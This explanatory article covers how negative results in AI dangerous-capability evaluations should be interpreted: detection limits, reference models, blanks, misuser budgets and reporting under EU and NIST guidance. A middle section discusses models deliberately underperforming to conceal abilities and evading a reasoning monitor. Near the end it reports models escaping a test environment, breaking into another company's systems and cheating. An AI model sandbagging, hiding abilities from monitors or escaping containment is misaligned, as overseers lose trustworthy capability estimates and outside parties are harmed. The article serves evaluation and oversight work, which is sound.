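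These tests make a negative result more precise, but they don't address weak elicitation. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi call the quantity being tested the model's true capability rate, but the attempts only provide evidence about the model's success rate under the elicitation procedure used.

### How much a negative result should change the odds

A negative result is evidence that a capability is absent only if the procedure detects it more often in models that have it than in models that lack it. Let q₁ be the probability of a positive result from a capable model and q₀ the probability from an incapable one. After n independent negative results, the odds that the model is capable are multiplied by

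[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n.

Kaur invents an example in which a campaign succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One negative result then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.10/0.90, or one ninth. An evaluator who began with even odds would now put the probability that it is unsafe at 10%.

Kaur compares this with a second campaign that also succeeds on 90% of unsafe models, but on 85% of safe ones. One negative result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.10/0.15, or two thirds, and five multiply them by about 0.13. The evaluator would then put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 12%, so five negative results from the second campaign are slightly weaker evidence than one from the first. Readers could not see this difference in a report that gave only the 90% success rate.

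In a capability evaluation, the results on blanks show how often a procedure gives positive results on incapable models. For a capability at the LOD95, which the procedure detects 95% of the time, a negative result reduces the odds that the model has the capability by a factor of 20 if no blanks test positive, 10 if half do, and 2 if 90% do. For a weaker capability that the procedure detects 26% of the time, the factor is about 1.4 even if no blanks test positive.

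How strong the evidence needs to be depends on the decision. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that deploying an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the regulator starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, the evidence must reduce those odds at least 100-fold. Negative results from two independent campaigns at LOD95 with perfect blanks would reduce them 400-fold. But a second team that lacks the same essential tool as the first adds no evidence, and its result shouldn't count as an independent replication.

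Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build reference models known to have a capability, but almost never report how often their procedures detect it in those models. Without that rate, readers can't tell how much a negative result should change their minds.

### Models that conceal what they can do

Results on reference models are misleading if the model under test hides its ability better than they do. Deliberate underperformance could then keep the probability of detection below 95% at any level of effort. Suppose that a share s of capable models conceal the capability so well that the procedure never finds it, while the rest follow the simple curve. Then

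POD = (1 − s) · (1 − exp(−a·p·k)).

The table shows the consequences, assuming that blanks never test positive.

| Share that conceal perfectly | LOD95 compared with no concealment | Largest reduction in the odds from a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | the same | no limit |
| 1% | 1.07 times as high | 100-fold |
| 4% | 1.5 times as high | 25-fold |
| 5% | none | 20-fold |
| 10% | none | 10-fold |

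A small rate of perfect concealment, s, hardly changes the detection limit, but the limit disappears when s reaches 5%. For a single new model, s is a judgement about how likely the model is to conceal its ability perfectly. Tests on model organisms can't measure that likelihood, because researchers chose how those models would behave.

Evaluators have long accepted that a system's success on a task shows more about its capability than a failure does. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, explain that completing a task establishes a lower bound on a system's capability. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, tries to prove that behavioural tests can't also establish an upper bound.

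The theory starts from what a model or an evaluator can tell apart. A model that can't tell two inputs apart has to respond to both in the same way. If they require different responses, it will get at least one wrong, and an evaluator who tests both can catch the mistake. A model that can tell them apart can give the correct responses, or it can ignore the difference and respond as a weaker model would.

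Mahran gives the example of a judge who sees worked solutions but checks only the final answers. A stronger model reads both the reasoning and the answer, while a weaker one reads only the answer. If the stronger model responds exactly as the weaker one would, the judge can't tell them apart. Adding a second judge who checks the reasoning makes the test harder to pass. But if the stronger model keeps responding as before, it now fails in the same places as the weaker one, and the judges still can't tell whether a model is hiding an ability or lacks it.

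Mahran concludes that anyone who uses behavioural tests alone to argue that a model lacks an ability must assume the model is cooperating. Harder tasks, better scaffolds and more attempts won't expose a model that perfectly imitates a weaker one, so its detection curve would be flat.

The proof shows that a perfect imitation is possible in principle, but not that a real model could work out how to produce one or would try to. Producing one would require knowing how the weaker model behaves on every test. The proof also relies on the strong assumptions that nothing carries over from one test to the next and that a model either can or can't distinguish two inputs. Real models' distinctions are often noisy.

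Evidence suggests that current models are imperfect at concealing deliberate underperformance. Mahran describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which models tried to underperform while a monitor read their reasoning. The monitor caught most of the attempts in which a model did underperform, missing 2% to 6% when the models didn't know about the monitor and 16% to 36% when they did.

The proof's most important limit for elicitation is that it applies only to a fixed model. Fine-tuning changes the model, so it may expose an ability that no test of the original could. A Redwood Research analysis that predates Mahran's paper explains why this might work. If a model holds back on the test tasks, it will probably hold back on similar training tasks too. This would lower its training scores, so training would tend to remove the behaviour. Not holding back is also simple to learn, so a few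 examples may be enough to teach it, just as a few examples can remove a model's refusals.

A model that deliberately underperforms on many tasks to conceal an ability is likely to lose that tendency during ordinary training. If it underperforms on only a few tasks, its low scores on them may look suspicious, though less so when evaluators don't know what scores to expect.

Redwood Research also explains how the argument can fail. An evaluator with ten dangerous tasks might use five for training and five for testing, and the model might hold back only on one of the test tasks. If the model is better than the people who write the demonstrations, copying their demonstrations won't bring out its full ability. In reinforcement learning, a model that avoids its best strategy never gets rewarded for using it. Redwood Research thought that models at the time couldn't deliberately underperform on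 chosen tasks, but evaluators can't rely on that judgement for newer models.

More recent experiments support training as a remedy under some conditions. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) tested models trained to underperform in mathematics, science and competitive programming. Supervised fine-tuning combined with reinforcement learning reliably brought out their abilities, even when the supervisors were too weak to check all the work. According to a summary by MATS, a research training programme, this works only if the models can't tell training from deployment. Models that could tell performed well in training but underperformed again afterwards.

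Mahran's proof is compatible with Redwood Research's argument because the proof is about testing a fixed model and the argument is about changing the model. Evaluators need to know whether a particular training procedure overcomes a particular kind of concealment. They can test this on model organisms, but only for kinds of concealment that researchers know how to create. It is therefore better to report the absence of training-resistant concealment as an assumption, with the evidence for it, than to include a guess about s in the detection limit.

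Evaluators can also look for evidence that the model can't control. Mahran shows that a model that controls one source of information can hide only what all the other sources miss, provided that the evaluator checks the sources against one another. A system log that the model can't edit is more useful for this purpose than the model's own explanation of its behavior.

### Whose budget matters

A detection limit describes what the evaluator would have found, but the risk depends on what other people can do with the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, frames the question as what a model could enable a particular actor to accomplish. A detection limit that is reassuring about one actor may therefore be useless for judging the risk from another.

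The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), takes a similar approach. It requires developers to match the tools and scaffolds they expect people to use with the model, as well as the elicitation abilities of likely misusers.

In an example from Redwood Research, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more labour and skill than the lone terrorists it stands in for. The team has less of both than the whole community working on open models, but it can use the methods that community publishes, as terrorists would.

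A negative result doesn't show that misuse is unlikely if the evaluator has only matched the misuser's effort. Suppose both make 300 attempts with the same elicitation efficiency. If the model is at the detection limit, each has a 95% chance of at least one success, and the chance is almost as high for a model just below the limit. In 5% or slightly more of such cases, the evaluator will see no successes and the misuser will probably succeed.

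To calculate how much more effort the evaluator needs, let E be the evaluator's effective attempts, meaning the number of attempts multiplied by elicitation efficiency, and M the misuser's. The evaluator's detection limit is about 3/E. With a model at that limit, the misuser's chance of at least one success is

1 − exp(−3M/E).

To keep this chance below 50%, the evaluator needs about 4.3 times as many effective attempts as the misuser. Keeping it below 20% takes 13 times as many, and keeping it below 5% takes 58 times as many. If the misuser can make 300 attempts, an equally efficient evaluator would need about 17,500 to keep the chance below 5%.

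Better access can partly make up for an evaluator making fewer attempts than a misuser would. The European Commission's code requires developers to give evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. If safeguards reduce a misuser's efficiency to a tenth of the evaluator's, the evaluator needs only a tenth as many attempts. But the evaluator shouldn't count on this advantage if the safeguards might fail.

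When a model is widely available, a thousand people who each make ten attempts make 10,000 in total, and for some dangers a single success is enough. An evaluator should therefore decide whether the threat is one group with a known budget or everyone with access. Adding up attempts this way overstates the risk for tasks on which misusers can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, because they must recognise a success to use it.

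### When a result expires

A detection limit also provides little information about elicitation methods developed after the evaluation. In principle, a limit on the true success rate covers better methods, because the true rate assumes ideal elicitation. But an evaluator measures a reference model's true rate by giving it the password and the tools available at the time, and a future tool might raise the success rate above the measured rate.

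*Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers can justify claims that AI systems are safe, recommends a large safety margin for arguments that a system is incapable of causing a catastrophe. It gives the example of GPT-2, a weak early language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Even so, developers would find it hard to rule out that later improvements in scaffolding will make AI systems dangerous.

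Redwood Research suggests forecasting how methods will improve and repeating evaluations as they change. This works best if the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can restrict access after a worrying result. Once the developer has published the model's weights, people can still learn about a risk from a later evaluation, but the developer can't undo the release.

The European Commission's code requires developers to update their reports if something seriously undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Examples include further training, new tools, more computing power at the time of use, and major improvements in evaluation methods. Developers must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the six-month update if nothing about the model has changed since the last report or if they will release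 a more capable model within a month.

Six months is a reasonable limit on how long to rely on a negative result, but a new scaffold could make the result obsolete much sooner. An evaluator can check this with little effort by trying each new method on the reference models. If a new method elicits 80% of their true success rate where the old procedure elicited 40%, its users need only half as many attempts as before. The evaluator should then compare the misuser's increased effective attempts with the original budget and repeat the evaluation if the margin is too small. Cheaper tokens have a similar effect because the same money buys more attempts.

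### A draft report entry

The following entry for an invented model uses the detection limit from the earlier worked example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Breaking into a simulated company network of a specified design without human help |
| Threat | A small criminal group with ordinary paid access, no fine-tuning and up to 50 attempts |
| Model tested | Model X, June version, on the developer's own servers with safeguards off |
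| Cutoff | At least one success, confirmed by a person who has read the transcript |
| Attempts and tokens | 200 independent attempts of up to 50 million tokens each |
| Other elicitation | Plan-first prompts, command line and browser, 48 staff hours, no fine-tuning |
| Procedure version | 2.3, fixed before testing began |
| Result | No successes; rate under this procedure below 1.5%, with 95% confidence |
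| LOD95 | True success rate of 10% per attempt, for at least 97.5% of teams (95% interval: 6% to 17%) |
| Reference models | Password-locked and circuit-broken models tested by ten teams; the higher of the two limits reported |
| Blanks | No detections in 20 campaigns; false-positive rate below 14%, with 95% confidence |
| Concealment check | Fine-tuning on 16 correct demonstrations did not reveal the capability; the same training did so in both kinds of reference model |
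| Assumptions | The capability is no harder to elicit than the planted ones, and no concealment survives the fine-tuning check |
| Expiry | Six months, or earlier if the model, its tools or the best elicitation methods change substantially |

The cutoff requires a person to read the transcript because a model can appear to succeed by cheating. CSIS describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment, broke into another company's systems and obtained information that helped them cheat. Such a run may show a dangerous capability, but not necessarily the one named in the first line of the entry.

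The entry also shows that the evaluation is too small for the stated threat. If the criminal group elicits 40% of the model's true success rate, and that rate is just under 10%, each attempt has about a 4% chance of success. Over 50 attempts, the group has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The result is reasonable evidence that the model isn't a reliable hacking tool, but it doesn't show that this group would fail.

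To reduce the group's chance to 5%, the evaluator would need a cautious detection limit of about 0.26%. With the same differences between teams, that would take about 7,800 attempts and cost $78,000 for one task at UK AISI's average price per run. A large developer could afford this, although a full calibration would cost more. If a report contained only "no successes in 200 attempts", readers would have no reason to ask for the larger test.

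A report should list the detection limit (LOD95) and the result on separate lines, because the limit describes the procedure and would be the same if the model had succeeded. If an evaluator changes the prompts after seeing the first failures, the old limit no longer applies. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), joint guidance from government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes preregistration as best practice. Evaluators write down and approve the experiments and draft the report before they start work on the model, which would make later changes easy to spot.

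### What current rules and reports include

The code and the joint guidance cover several parts of this entry. They leave out the parts that require reference models.

| Part of the entry | European Commission's code | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and cutoff | Description of the tests, tasks and scoring | Definition of what the evaluation measures and how it is scored |
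| Elicitation budget | Description of the elicitation and of the evaluators' resources | Settings, number of trials and a record of each change |
| Uncertainty | Uncertainties about how people will use the model | Standard errors or intervals for the results |
| LOD95, reference models and blanks | Not required | Not included |
| Assumptions | Foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the safety justification | Interpretation of results is outside the scope |
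| Expiry | Updates after major changes, and usually every six months | Not included |

The European Commission's code has some useful requirements that the draft entry lacks. Developers must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which could help a reader notice truncated instructions or refusals. They must also give evaluation teams enough time, with a suggested minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations. These requirements improve elicitation but don't measure how often it fails.

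Developers send these reports to the EU's AI Office, so the public may not see them. The Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can comply with those rules in ways other than following the Code.

One exemption in the European Commission's code could make missed capabilities harder to find. A developer doesn't need an independent external evaluation if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of no other reason to expect materially greater risk. If the original evaluation missed a capability and the lightweight benchmarks miss it too, a new model with the same capability may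 qualify for the exemption. Reporting each test's detection limit would show how likely this is.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published draft voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, with sections on choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. NIST announced the first public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026, with comments open until the end of March. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was still citing the draft in its own guidance in July.

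In a companion document, AI 800-3, NIST recommends statistical models that often estimate uncertainty more precisely than current methods, and illustrates them with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. Better error bars would help evaluators compare scores, but they describe uncertainty about performance under the chosen procedure and can't show how much capability that procedure failed to elicit.

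Developers' public reports give less information than these documents recommend. A November 2025 report by the Future of Life Institute compares what eight developers disclosed about elicitation. For one developer, it records flexible token limits in cybersecurity evaluations and results for five attempts per task in some evaluations of weapons-related knowledge. These details describe part of the elicitation budget, but not how often that budget would miss a capability.

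In a preliminary review of nine disclosures from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outputs and trials. None of the disclosures reported how strongly the trials were correlated. UK AISI has called for evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. It found that some organisations do this, but practice is inconsistent.

Kaur proposes a reporting template that is close to the draft entry, with the number of independent trials, the upper confidence bound, the detection rate on a named reference model and the false-positive rate. It gives one detection rate instead of a curve, so readers learn how often the procedure detects a capability as strong as the reference model's, but not how weak a capability it could detect. Evaluators could use the template after calibrating on a single model, then replace the single rate with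 an LOD95 once they have tested models of several strengths.
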